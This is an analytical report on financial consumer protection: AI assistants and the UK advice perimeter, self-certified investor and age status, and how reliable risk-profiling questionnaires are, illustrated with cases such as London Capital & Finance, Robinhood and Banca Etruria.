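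The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI might change retail financial services by 2030. The Mills Review, published on 6 July 2026, found the UK's framework broadly sound. The regulatory perimeter depends on the activity, so the same rules apply to a bank, a technology firm or any other business that carries it out. But the review found that general-purpose assistants put pressure on the perimeter by shaping people's decisions from outside it. It also warned that the assistants' business model could change before oversight does. Paid placement or referral fees would give an assistant's provider much the same conflict of interest as the driver's bank.

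The review mainly recommended a further review, within three to six months, before any decision to move the perimeter. This would cover how people use general-purpose assistants for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm results. Lawyers would examine how the boundary between advice and guidance works in a conversation, and whether the provider of a general tool is giving advice "by way of business", as the law requires for regulation to apply. The FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter, or leave things as they are. The review also suggested that, in the longer term, the FCA seek stronger powers, including direct use of a regime that lets the Treasury regulate a specific activity without requiring every business involved to become fully authorised.

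The FCA's current position is that general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit, but that a tool deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it. Its reason is that general tools "aren't set up" to help people with financial advice or decisions. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026), of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, disputes this. Fatchett asked several widely available models for specific financial advice, and argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", while accepting that there are real legal complications.

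The wording of UK law gives the challenge considerable support. Since 2018, most authorised firms have needed permission to advise on investments only if they make personal recommendations. A wider definition still applies to unauthorised businesses, including the typical chatbot provider. It covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, whether or not the advice is personal. An assistant that calls one named fund a better buy than another could meet that definition without knowing anything about the user. The definition applies regardless of what the adviser was set up to do. Purpose does matter for a separate exemption for newspapers and information services whose main purpose is not investment advice, but it is far from clear that this exemption covers a private answer to one person's question.

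The "by way of business" test supports the FCA's reading. A company that sells access to a general writing and research tool may not be in the business of investment advice merely because some users ask about funds, just as a telephone company is not. The comparison is imperfect because a telephone company does not compose the answer. The policy consequences also favour the FCA's reading. Giving regulated advice without authorisation is a criminal offence in the UK, so if the FCA adopted the stricter reading, providers would probably block questions about investments altogether, and people who cannot afford an adviser would lose most.

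The case for leaving assistants outside the regulatory perimeter is therefore stronger as policy than as a reading of the statute. A permanent test based on what a tool is set up to do would have the weakness that the Belgian and French supervisors were trying to fix. A provider could stay outside the perimeter by never describing its assistant as a financial tool, however many people used it as one.

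### The FCA's answer in October 2026

Members of the House of Lords had pressed the FCA on the question by early September (Hughes, 2026, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*). The FCA responded in a speech on 19 October by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. She rejected simply expanding the FCA's remit and favoured making the existing boundary clear (Rusu, 2026, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*). Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, confirmed that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI (Professional Adviser, 2026, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*).

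EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reported that Rusu asked providers of general-purpose tools to attach "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial information and advice, but set no deadline. The FCA is also incorporating six of the Mills Review's seven recommendations into its existing work. EconoTimes does not identify the seventh, so it is unclear from the article whether the perimeter review is going ahead.

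Making the boundary clear will take work, because many users do not know where it is. On 24 July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. Of all respondents, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio and 29% for social media influencers. Forty-four percent wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong.

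The 44% may include respondents who were not clearly mistaken, because the FCA says a purpose-built advice tool probably is regulated and some may have had a bank's tool in mind. An earlier survey for the FCA avoided this ambiguity by describing advice on investment options from a general-purpose tool. According to EconoTimes, only 40% of the 5,026 financial services consumers surveyed correctly identified that they would have no formal route to recourse, so confusion about the boundary is evidently not limited to young people.

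Respondents were more realistic about accuracy than about protection. In the July survey, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood the need to check its sources. Most of these users would learn nothing new from a disclaimer that says only that an assistant can make mistakes. They are less likely to know that nobody owes them redress.

### Detecting advice spread over a conversation

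Any rule that depends on whether an assistant has given advice needs a way to identify that advice, which may be spread across several answers. The driver might ask an assistant what a structured note is, then how often shares in large companies fall by 40%, then what a retired person with €80,000 should keep in cash. The answers could together amount to advice even if each could pass as information.

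Li and colleagues tested whether language models can spot this. Because real conversations with reliable labels are scarce, they had models write artificial ones of five or ten turns. In the "sequential" type, the user pushes step by step towards an explicit recommendation. In the "contextual" type, each reply looks harmless, and only the conversation as a whole amounts to advice. A language model judged which conversations contained advice, and the researchers measured recall, the share of advice conversations that a detector caught. They ran the detector with no examples, with six random examples, and with the six examples most similar to the conversation being checked.

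| Investment advice caught | Five turns | Ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, no examples | 92% | 75% |
| Contextual, no examples | 54% | 42% |
| Sequential, similar examples | 92% | 83% |
| Contextual, similar examples | 83% | 84% |

Without examples, the detector missed more than half of the contextual advice in long conversations, and it often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Well-chosen examples fixed most of the problem. The experiment mainly used OpenAI models from 2024, so current models may well do better.

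The labels are a bigger limitation than the age of the models. A language model supplied them, so the percentages measure agreement between models, not agreement with a lawyer or regulator. One of the paper's examples of contextual advice is a conversation about the risks of high-yield bonds, in which the assistant explains yields and suggests diversifying but never names a bond to buy. That is probably not a personal recommendation under the European definition. Li and colleagues say their categories are not a legal definition, and improving the detector would not produce one.

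The paper also gives no false-alarm rate, and a detector that flagged every conversation would score 100% on recall. Suppose that 2% of a million conversations contain investment advice, and that a detector catches 84% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would catch 16,800 of the 20,000 advice conversations and raise 49,000 false alarms, so about three flags in four would be wrong. The 2% and the 5% are invented, but even a modest error rate produces many false alarms when advice is a small share of conversations with an assistant.

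How much that matters depends on what the rule requires after a flag. If the assistant has to refuse, 49,000 people lose an answer they were entitled to, and so do many of the 16,800 whose advice was good. If it only has to ask another question, such as whether the user could afford to lose the money, a false alarm takes a few seconds of the user's time. Requiring a question instead of a refusal therefore lets the drafter use a broader trigger and gives providers less reason to remove anything personal from their answers.

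## Letting people certify their own status

Even when the rules cover a firm's marketing or advice, the customer can be left unprotected, because most regimes let people give up protection if they are rich or experienced enough. Some regimes accept the customer's own statement that they qualify. If a salesperson in Britain talked the bus driver into signing a statement claiming £250,000 in assets, an unregulated company could send the driver promotions that no authorised firm had checked.

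### Why people may give up protection

A competent adult can bet €60,000 on horses or put it into a cousin's restaurant without anyone's approval, and it is not obvious why buying shares in a start-up should be different. A wealthy options trader who understands the driver's note gains nothing from a suitability questionnaire and may lose access to products that firms will not offer to ordinary customers. UK law gives this view some weight by requiring the FCA to have regard to the principle that consumers should take responsibility for their decisions, as the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee noted in 2021.

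An opt-out can also save small companies money. In the UK, a business that is not authorised must normally pay an authorised firm to approve its investment marketing, which is expensive for a start-up seeking modest sums from a few private investors ("business angels"). HM Treasury's *Financial promotion exemptions for high net worth individuals and sophisticated investors* (2021) explains that the government created exemptions in 2001 to spare such companies this cost. It cites an estimate that 15,000 angel-backed businesses had a combined turnover of over £9 billion and provided 69,700 jobs, but these figures don't show how much of the angels' investment depended on the exemptions.

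The exemptions originally relied on third parties to certify investors. Under the 2001 rules, an accountant or employer had to certify that an investor was wealthy, and an authorised firm had to certify that an investor was sophisticated, but few of these certifiers took part. Sophistication is a matter of judgement, and firms feared that investors who lost money would blame them. Firms that did agree charged for the checks. Wealth was easier to certify, but many angel investors were serial entrepreneurs with no employer to ask. So in 2005 the government let investors certify themselves. Anyone who proposes independent verification today has to explain why certifiers would now be willing to do it.

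### What people declare and who checks it

| Route out of protection | What the person declares | Who checks | Who gains if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK high net worth | Income of £100,000 or net assets of £250,000 | Nobody has to | The company raising money and anyone it pays to find investors |
| UK self-certified sophisticated | One of four kinds of business or investing experience | Nobody has to | The same |
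| US accredited investor, private offering | Usually income above $200,000 or net worth above $1 million | The company, which needs a reasonable belief | The company and its salespeople |
| US accredited investor, advertised offering | The same | The company, which must take reasonable steps to verify | The same |
| MiFID II professional client on request | A wish to be treated as a professional | The firm, which must assess the client | The firm |

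The UK statements apply only to investments connected with unlisted companies. A person can qualify as sophisticated by belonging to a network of business angels for six months, making more than one investment in an unlisted company in two years, working in private equity or small-business finance, or being a director of a company with a turnover of £1 million. The seller must "believe on reasonable grounds" that the investor qualifies, but HM Treasury has taken the view that a signed statement is enough. Sedulo's *Our Self-Certified Sophisticated Investor and High Net Worth Individual statements* warns that investors who sign may have no right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

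The US test lets companies sell securities without the disclosures that a public offering requires. A company that raises money privately can generally rely on the investor's answers to a questionnaire unless it has reason to doubt them. If it advertises to the public, where strangers are most likely to respond, it has to do more, such as looking at tax returns or getting a letter from the investor's accountant.

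Under MiFID II, a client must ask in writing to be treated as a professional. The firm then assesses the client's expertise, and the client must meet at least two of three criteria: frequent large trades over the past year, a portfolio above €500,000, or a year in a relevant financial job. The firm must also warn the client about the protections they will lose. This check is weak because the firm doing it wants the client's business. For example, a broker that sells leveraged bets on share prices can offer professionals much more leverage than it is allowed to offer retail clients.

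Fixed thresholds also let more people qualify over time. An income of £100,000 put somebody in the top 1% of UK earners in 2001 but only in the top 3% in 2019, according to HM Treasury. The US income and wealth thresholds for individuals date from 1982. SEC staff estimated in a 2023 review that the share of households qualifying had risen from about 2% in 1983 to more than 18% in 2022.

Nobody seems to know how many UK statements are false, but the available evidence suggests that many are. When the FCA tested the statements on consumers, many more people signed than met the criteria. In an investigation of one firm that marketed unlisted securities, 71% of investors could not remember which category they had put themselves in. HM Treasury also describes firms that coached ordinary investors on what to answer, or told them the signature was a formality. An investor who later objects has to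 prove this, which is difficult if the coaching happened by telephone. The autonomy argument is strong for people who know what they are giving up, but most of the 71% can hardly have known.

The people handling the paperwork may also have a stake in the sale. In one Financial Ombudsman Service decision, an investor, Mr M, certified that he was high net worth to buy shares in an unlisted company. UK applicants returned their signed documents to a financial adviser, and the company had granted that adviser an option to buy shares in the offer. By signing, investors also agreed that they had not relied on the adviser for advice.

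### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold mini-bonds, which are loans that investors make to a company and cannot sell on. By December 2018 it had issued more than 16,700 of them to 11,625 people, most at interest rates between 6.5% and 9.3%. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2023) puts investors' losses at about £237.2 million, before any recoveries.

Many buyers had been looking for a savings account. LCF funded comparison websites that looked independent, and it paid search engines about £13.5 million to promote them. Somebody who searched for the best rate on an ISA, a tax-free savings account, might find a table with LCF's 8.95% at the top, above bank accounts paying around 2%. More than a third of bondholders had visited one of these sites before investing.

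LCF told investors that it lent their money to carefully selected small businesses and held security against the loans. In fact, it lent to 12 connected companies, mostly without security that could be sold to recover the money. It also did not disclose that fees took 25.5% of every pound invested. These fees included a 25% commission for its sales agent, Surge Financial, according to Nazir in *High Court rules London Capital & Finance operated as Ponzi scheme*. The court ruled in November 2024 that LCF was a Ponzi scheme because it had relied on new investors' money to pay earlier ones.

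The FCA had chances to stop it. *Report of the Independent Investigation* (Gloster, 2020) found that the regulator repeatedly made LCF correct misleading promotions in 2016 and 2017 and closed the file each time. In April 2017 staff noticed that LCF's website had gone back to the version they had already objected to. LCF blamed its technical providers, and the team agreed that the case did not merit a mention in their weekly report. The FCA finally ordered LCF to withdraw its marketing in December 2018, and the company went into administration the following month.

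The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, later told the Treasury Committee that in LCF and other cases vulnerable people could be "coached through the system, to tick that they are sophisticated". LCF is weaker evidence against self-certification than its frequent use in that argument suggests. The committee did not say how many bondholders had certified themselves. The FCA had authorised LCF as a credit broker in June 2016, so LCF could approve its own marketing and did not need the exemptions for unauthorised companies. Separate FCA rules limited who could receive a direct offer of such bonds, but Gloster found that many of LCF's promotions apparently did not count as direct offers.

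Those rules also had a category for "restricted investors", who promised to put no more than a tenth of their assets into such products. In *London Capital and Finance*, a thread on a consumer forum, eskbanker quoted a bondholder who recalled that many people had chosen that category because they were neither wealthy nor sophisticated. One anonymous post is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the other evidence. LCF could probably have sold most of its bonds even if no buyer had falsely claimed to be sophisticated.

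The FCA's January 2020 ban on mass-marketing speculative mini-bonds to retail investors provides better evidence. The ban exempted wealthy and sophisticated investors. Rathi told the committee that it led to "heavier use of the exemptions", with people being coached to certify themselves online with a click. When investors can certify their own exemption, a ban makes false declarations more valuable to sellers.

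The FCA censured LCF instead of fining it because the firm was insolvent. It banned LCF's compliance director, Floris Huisamen, and fined him £31,850 after a discount for settling. By April 2021 the industry's compensation scheme had paid £57.6 million to 2,871 bondholders, but it could pay only those who had received advice, rather than just information, from LCF. The Treasury set up a separate scheme for the others, which paid £115 million, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *FCA censures London Capital & Finance* (2023). The autonomy argument rests on the assumption that people who waive protection bear their own losses, but in this case taxpayers bore a large part of them.

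### Robinhood's approval bots

US brokers must check whether options are appropriate for a customer before approving the customer to trade them. Robinhood, a commission-free trading app, automated these approvals with software its staff called "option account approval bots". FINRA found in 2021 that the firm had failed to exercise due diligence in approving customers since it began offering options in December 2017.

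The bots relied on customers' own answers and often accepted answers that contradicted each other. For example, a 19-year-old who claims three years of experience with options would have started at 16, too young to open an account. Robinhood approved thousands of customers who failed its own criteria or whose accounts contained warning signs, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay record $70 million in Finra settlement*. The firm's supervisors had only limited oversight of the process. Robinhood also had a financial reason to approve people, because trading firms paid it for customers' orders and it earned more from options than from shares.

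Faegre Drinker's *Robinhood's $70 Million FINRA Penalty* (2021) reports that Robinhood agreed to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.5 million in restitution to 2,832 customers. The settlement covered several failings in addition to careless approvals. More than $7 million of the restitution was for losses caused by false or misleading information, and most of the rest was for system outages. FINRA described one customer who left a note before his death saying he did not understand how he could have bought securities with borrowed money, because he believed he had never turned that feature on. Robinhood had also shown him an inaccurate negative cash balance. It is unknown how much customers lost because the bots wrongly approved them.

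Unlike the sellers of unlisted shares in Britain, Robinhood was legally required to check what customers told it. It also had the data to do so, because customers stated their age and length of experience in the same application. A duty to verify achieves little if a firm can meet it with software that approves contradictory answers. The record penalty did not end Robinhood's problems with verification. In 2025 FINRA took action over thousands of accounts that the firm had opened without reasonably verifying them, according to Willkie (2025).

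### The UK's thresholds go up and come down

On 31 January 2024 the UK raised the thresholds for high-net-worth investors to £170,000 of income or £430,000 of net assets, the figures in a template *High Net Worth Investor Statement*. It also tightened the criteria for sophisticated investors. Proskauer notes that the government restored the old criteria eight weeks later, on 27 March, without consulting anyone.

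The technology sector and angel investors had warned that start-ups would lose funding (Linklaters, 2024), and critics expected women and ethnic minority investors to suffer disproportionately (Goodwin, 2024). The second concern is plausible, because a higher income threshold excludes more people from groups that earn less on average, including some who understand start-ups well. But the new thresholds didn't last long enough for anyone to measure their effect on funding or mis-selling, so the government had to decide based on competing predictions.

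The critics seem not to have used a stronger argument, which is that a higher threshold mainly excludes honest people when nobody checks the declaration. A salesperson who coaches an investor to claim £100,000 can coach them to claim £170,000 instead. The increase would still have protected people who truthfully met the old threshold but could not afford to lose the money, such as a pensioner who had moved a £260,000 pension pot into a bank account. HM Treasury had worried about this group because pension savings count as assets only after withdrawal.

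### New rules for professional clients

The FCA has since turned to clients who ask to be treated as professionals. Its December 2025 proposals partly respond to firms that offered incentives to "opt up" and presented professional status as superior, according to DLA Piper's *FCA consulting on strengthening client categorisation rules* (2026). But the proposals would also make it easier for some people to give up protection. The existing test combines a judgement of expertise with what CMS's *FCA consults on liberalising client categorisation, and rationalising conflicts of interest rules* calls "rigid quantitative tests", and the FCA would give more weight to the judgement and less to the quantitative tests.

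Clients with more than £10 million in cash and investments would have a separate route with no structured assessment of expertise, although Macfarlanes notes that firms would still need their informed consent. The £10 million threshold is 40 times the net assets required for the high-net-worth exemption. Clients with that much money can usually absorb the loss from a bad investment, even one they didn't understand, and firms can confirm the amount from account statements.

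Within a year of the rules taking effect, firms would also have to review every existing client who had opted up. The FCA wants to find "historically miscategorised clients", a phrase quoted in Nazir's *FCA proposes overhaul of client categorisation rules*. The consultation closed in February 2026, and final rules are to follow. The EU still uses the old test.

### Self-declared age

AI assistants rarely ask people whether they are sophisticated users, but most ask them to give a date of birth or confirm that they are old enough. A child who answers falsely loses whatever protection the provider reserves for minors.

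The best figures on how often this happens come from social media. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, estimated in 2022 that 32% of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had a registered age of 18 or over. In 2024, it estimated that 22% of children in that age group claimed to be adults. Many end up with adult profiles unintentionally, because they overstated their age to open an account when they were younger. A child who claims to be 13 at age 8 will be registered as 18 at age 13. There is little reason to expect children to be more honest with assistants.

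In 2025 and 2026 the main providers began to look beyond the declaration, to different degrees:

- **OpenAI** announced an age-prediction system for ChatGPT in September 2025 and began a wide release in January 2026. The system uses the stated age along with signals such as the times of day when somebody is active and how long the account has existed. If it is unsure, it applies the settings for under-18s. An adult whom it gets wrong can prove their age to Persona, an identity-checking company, for example with a selfie.
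- **Google** started estimating the ages of US account holders in 2025, using signals such as their searches and the videos they watched. Adults could correct a mistake with an identity document or a selfie.
- **Anthropic** requires users of Claude to be at least 18. It explained in December 2025 that software flags conversations in which users say they are younger, and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. A child who never mentions their age is harder to catch, and the company was working on detecting subtler signs.
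- **Character.AI**, a service for chatting with invented characters, went furthest. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations, and it introduced its own age model along with checks by Persona.

Providers have published little about how often these systems are wrong. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. That would be better than Ofcom's figures for self-declaration, though the groups are not the same. With millions of young users, an error rate of 12% still leaves many children with adult settings.

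Estimating age from a face is imprecise. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six algorithms in 2024, the best was wrong by about three years on average on one large set of visa photographs. A provider that admitted everyone who looked at least 18 would therefore let in many 16-year-olds. It could require a document from anyone who looked under 25, but then most adults between 18 and 24 would have to show one.

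Collecting those documents creates its own risk. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's system and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Some of those users had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. Behavioural estimates avoid collecting documents from everyone, but the provider has to analyse the activity of all its users, most of them adults, to find the children. A person who asks an assistant about an illness or a divorce may object to either method. That objection is stronger than an investor's objection to showing a bank statement, because the investor can decline the investment, while a general-purpose assistant is becoming hard to do without.

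Claims about a user's profession are harder to assess because people make them mid-conversation. Somebody who asks about a drug's maximum dose may say they are a nurse. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, allows more latitude on such questions when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, but warns that people may pose as one. An assistant can sensibly accept the claim if the answer is in any pharmacy handbook. If a false claim could help somebody kill a third party, the autonomy argument no longer applies, and the provider should confirm the profession outside the conversation, for example through an employer's account or a professional register.

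### A test for drafters

Before letting people certify their own status, a drafter can ask whether the provider profits when the user ticks the box and whether anybody checks the claim. The UK investor exemptions fail both tests, because the provider profits and nobody checks. A date-of-birth box on an assistant also fails both if the provider earns more from adults or would otherwise have to turn the child away.

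The Robinhood case shows that the drafter has to ask what happens to a verifier who gets it wrong, as well as whether anyone verifies the claim. A firm that earns money from each approval will tend to approve too many people unless wrong approvals cost it more than they bring in. The British certifiers of 2001, by contrast, refused to sign because they had little to gain and could be held liable. Verification is more likely to work if the verifier earns the same fee whether it accepts or rejects a claim, and only has to confirm a fact, such as an age or a bank balance. A verifier asked to vouch for somebody's good judgement would have reason to refuse, as the British certifiers did.

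Checking everybody would be wasteful. A user who claims to be 15 should get a teenager's protection at once, because a false claim causes the user some inconvenience and rarely benefits the provider. Providers can verify only the claims that would remove protection and would do serious harm if wrong, so an adult who wants help with a tax return should not need to upload a passport.

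## Finding out about the person by questionnaire

Customers who keep their full protection still supply most of the information it depends on. Most advisory firms collect this information with a standard questionnaire and turn the answers into a score. Regulators have largely let firms decide what to ask and how to score the answers.

### From answers to a portfolio

Suppose the bus driver's bank uses the invented questionnaire below, in which each answer earns between one and four points.

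| Question | The driver's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| When will you need the money? | In three to five years | 2 |
| What do you want from it? | A steady income | 2 |
| Which investments have you held? | Only deposits | 1 |
| How well do you understand investments? | Fairly well | 3 |
| What would you do if your investments fell by 20%? | Sell some of them | 2 |

The driver scores 10. The bank classes anyone with 5 to 10 points as "cautious" and puts 20% of their money into shares. It puts in 50% for "balanced" customers, who score 11 to 15, and 80% for "adventurous" customers, who score more. If the driver had answered the last question with "wait for them to recover", which earns three points, the total would have been 11. The bank would then have put €30,000 of the driver's €60,000 into shares instead of €12,000. If shares fell by 40%, the driver would lose €12,000 instead of €4,800.

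That last answer is a guess, because somebody who has only held deposits has never watched an investment fall by 20%. The three points for knowledge rest on the driver's own opinion, which the previous answer gives some reason to doubt. No question covers whether the driver could afford the loss. Adding up the points also lets a strong answer cancel out a weak one. A customer who needs the money within a year earns one point for the first question, but would still be classed as balanced with three points for each of the last three.

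### The UK's review of 11 tools

All of these faults turned up in real questionnaires. In its 2011 report on suitability, the UK's Financial Services Authority examined 11 risk-profiling tools that firms had designed or bought. Nine had features that were very likely, in certain circumstances, to lead firms to misjudge how much risk a customer was willing and able to take.

Some of the questions were poor. In one, customers had to choose between a product that returned 5% a year on average with very little risk, one that returned 10% but could lose up to 15% in a year, and a mixture of the two. They needed to be good at mathematics to answer, and their real preference might not have been among the options. Another was whether they liked putting some of their money into risky investments, with no indication of how much money or how much risk. A third was when they would need their money back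 "or start receiving an income from it", and a retired person could easily have a different answer to each half.

The scoring was often too sensitive. The regulator saw cases in which changing any single answer would put a customer in a different risk category, as in the driver's example. Some of this is unavoidable, since any scale divided into bands will have people close to a border. The harm depends on how much the portfolios for neighbouring bands differ. At one firm, the portfolio for one category contained no shares, while the next could be more than half shares. Another firm gave middling points for "neither yes or no", so a customer who did not understand the questions could appear willing to take a medium amount of risk.

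Most advisers considered their customers' attitude to risk, but many neglected capacity for loss. Some firms also had no reliable way to identify people who should keep their money in cash, so those people could answer every question honestly and still be told to invest.

Nine of the 11 tools had a weakness, but that doesn't show how often they gave a wrong result or how often advisers noticed and corrected it. It is also unclear how many of the 199 failed files in which the investment did not match the customer's attitude to risk resulted from bad questionnaires, because some firms assessed the customer correctly and then chose the wrong product.

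The Financial Services Authority also described better practice. One firm assessed attitude to risk and capacity for loss separately, so that a high score on one could not hide a low score on the other. One tool tested each concept with several questions and highlighted conflicting answers, which prompted the adviser to discuss them with the customer.

### What the questionnaires measure

If questionnaires measured risk tolerance well, different firms' questionnaires would give similar results for the same person. De Palma and Picard (2010), in *Evaluation of MiFID questionnaires in France*, tested this for the French markets regulator. They collected 14 questionnaires from ten organisations, designed a more detailed one as a benchmark, and had each participant fill in three, including the benchmark.

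Among the firms that calculated a score, the highest correlation between two firms' scores was about 0.4. Half of the correlations were around 0.2, and one was only about 0.1. A correlation of 1 would mean that two firms' scores rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. At 0.2, one firm's score accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other's. The same person with the same plans could therefore expect quite different advice from different banks.

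Many firms were not asking for the information they needed, so better scoring would not have solved the problem. Even when de Palma and Picard scored each questionnaire in the best possible way, a third of them explained less than 10% of the variation in the benchmark, and the best explained 37.6%. Questionnaires that met more of MiFID's legal requirements did not necessarily measure risk tolerance better.

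The weak correlations between the banks' own scores do not depend on the benchmark, which is open to objection because the researchers designed it and a bank might define risk tolerance differently. *Investor Risk Profiling*, a brief from the CFA Institute Research Foundation, reports that questionnaires typically explain less than 15% of the variation in investors' risky holdings. That figure is weaker evidence, because what people own also depends on their wealth, past advice and inertia. *An Insight Into the Suitability Practice* (Mazzoli and Marinelli, 2011) discusses whether all firms should have to use the same questionnaire. That would remove the differences between banks' forms, but any fault in the common form would affect every customer.

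Italy has the best record of change over time. Linciano and Soccorso (2012), in *Assessing Investors' Risk Tolerance Through a Questionnaire*, studied the questionnaires used by a representative sample of Italian firms for Consob, the country's securities regulator. They found vague and complicated wording, and questions that often relied on customers to judge their own knowledge. Most firms also confused attitude to risk with how long the customer planned to invest, although a person with 20 years to wait may still hate losing money.

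Ten years later, *Profilazione della clientela ai fini della valutazione di adeguatezza* (Adria, Linciano and colleagues, 2022) looked at the questionnaires of 22 firms that together handled about half of Italian retail customers' assets. The questionnaires were clearer and more complete than in 2012. The average one had 34 questions, 19 of them about knowledge and experience. But 45% of the questionnaires still included questions in which customers rated their own knowledge, and only seven of the 22 firms asked explicitly about the ability to bear losses. Most firms checked customers' answers for contradictions, but fewer than half compared the answers with other information they held.

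Adria and colleagues also tested the scoring by having a computer fill in the questionnaires at random. Twelve of the firms sorted customers into four levels of risk, from low to high. Random answers produced a "low" profile 2% of the time at one of these firms and 87% at another. Since random answers contain no information about any customer, the difference comes entirely from how the firms wrote and scored their forms.

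Real customers do not answer at random, so this doesn't mean that most of them would get a different profile at another bank. Adria and colleagues found that the scoring leaned towards caution on average. But a "low" profile clearly means different things at different banks, so a supervisor who compared banks by their share of low-risk customers would partly be comparing their scoring systems.

### Self-assessment and altered profiles

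In 2020, 26 European supervisors examined 206 firms under a common plan. ESMA (2021) reported that most firms collected enough information, but a number of supervisors found firms that relied too much on customers' self-assessment without any objective check. In a few countries, some firms did not assess customers' ability to bear losses and used their risk tolerance instead. These firms were a minority, though not a negligible one in some countries, and ESMA gave no percentages.

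Supervisors also looked at what firms did to stop advisers from leading customers to change their profiles to fit a product. An adviser who wanted to sell the driver a product meant for balanced customers could ask, "Would you really sell? Most people wait for the recovery." If the driver changed the answer, the score would rise to 11 and the product would match the profile. The recommendation would then look suitable in a file review, unless the bank had kept the first answer.

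Several supervisors told ESMA that safeguards against this were missing or too weak. Others had seen firms impose a waiting period before a new profile took effect, limit how often it could change, or require approval from a central department. Most of the Italian firms for which Adria and colleagues had information used a safeguard of this kind, such as a 30-day delay for a change that raised the customer's risk level. A month's delay does very little harm to a long-term investor, even one who may have good reason to take more risk, such as a recent inheritance. Changes towards caution need no delay.

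Without effective safeguards, bank employees can falsify a customer's questionnaire to make a sale. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Banca Etruria*, an Italian press report, employees of that bank overstated customers' education on their MiFID questionnaires to sell them subordinated bonds. Such bonds lose their value before a bank's ordinary debts if the bank fails, and a rescue in November 2015 wiped these out. One form recorded a secondary school diploma for a woman of almost 90 who had left school after the third year of primary school, and she invested €40,000. Another recorded a degree for a 42-year-old who had never attended university.

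A branch manager told the newspaper la Repubblica that Banca Etruria's special administrators, who had been running the bank since February 2015, noticed the doctored questionnaires around June. The administrators then wrote to customers that their portfolios did not match their forms, as Blitz Quotidiano's *Banca Etruria un direttore negli ospizi a vendere* reports. Blitz Quotidiano's *Banche Etruria scoperta una cabina di regia* reports that prosecutors in Arezzo alleged that managers had directed the sale of the bonds and had identified customers with low-risk profiles as buyers.

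These are press accounts and allegations, and a few examples do not show how many forms the employees falsified. The accounts point to two failures. One is that an employee invented a diploma, so the questionnaire gave the bank a false reason to sell. The other is that the bank sold the bonds to a customer with a low-risk profile, failing to act on a questionnaire that may have been accurate. Better questions would not have prevented either failure, although the bank could have caught the first by asking to see the diploma.

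Italian guidelines on mass violations by banks, *Linee guida per la tipizzazione delle violazioni massive*, describe similar patterns, including risk profiles that do not fit the customer's age or assets and increases in a customer's assigned risk profile.

Under EU "bail-in" rules, a failing bank's bondholders can be made to bear its losses. Only 18% of the questionnaires in the 2022 study tested whether customers understood this, even though nearly all the questionnaires dated from between 2017 and 2020, at least a year after the Etruria bondholders had lost their money. Consob (2023) listed this gap among the remaining weaknesses.

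### What the sustainability questions added

When firms know too little about their customers, regulators often require them to ask more questions. Since August 2022, EU firms have had to ask customers about their "sustainability preferences", meaning whether and how far they want their money in investments that meet certain environmental or social criteria. The rule was a fairly clean test of what adding a question achieves, because few firms had asked before. Only two of the 22 Italian questionnaires had asked about these preferences, and neither firm used the answers in the customer's profile.

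ESMA (2026) reported on a review in which 29 supervisors examined 245 firms during 2024 and 2025. The questionnaires had become noticeably more detailed since the rule first applied, but some firms asked only about the types of sustainable product they already sold. Customers could often state what minimum share of an investment should count as sustainable, but few firms offered options up to 100%. For investments that meet the EU's taxonomy, an official list of environmentally sustainable activities, the options were often below 10%. Firms said they had set these ranges to match the products available.

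This approach has some merit, since a bank gains little by asking customers whether they want a product that does not exist. But a customer who would like half of an investment to meet the taxonomy, and who ticks the highest box, 10%, is recorded as wanting 10%. The bank can then sell them a product that matches the record. The customer never learns that the bank could not provide what they wanted, and might have looked elsewhere if they had known.

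The review also found that some firms treated customers who expressed a general interest in sustainability, but gave no details, as having no preference. Some offered customers without a preference only products that had no sustainability features, although ESMA's guidelines require firms to treat these customers as neutral. Firms could let customers adapt their preferences when no product matched, but some recorded only the final version, not the original preference or the reason for the change. The same gap in the records makes an altered risk profile hard to detect.

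ESMA asked supervisors to favour dialogue with firms over enforcement while the EU revises its sustainability rules, except for clear breaches or mis-selling. Some patience is reasonable because the legal definition is complicated, but this leniency also allows firms to keep a badly designed question for longer.

It is unclear whether customers got investments closer to their wishes. Adria and colleagues cite a mystery shopping exercise from late 2021, just before the rule, in which almost half of the advisers did not record the information they collected. It covered 210 visits in six European countries. The 2026 review shows that firms added questions, but it has no comparable figure to show how much the answers improved the advice.

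### How much one answer should count

People do not always answer even a well-worded question the same way twice. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US government survey of the same households in 2007 and 2009. Respondents said how much financial risk they were willing to take, choosing from four answers that ranged from none to substantial. Among the 3,712 households in which the same person responded both times, 41% chose a different answer the second time.

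The correlation between the two rounds was 0.47. If people's real attitudes stayed the same, this is the question's retest reliability, meaning that 47% of the variation in answers reflects real differences between people. The rest is noise from things like mood, a misread option or a worrying news story that morning.

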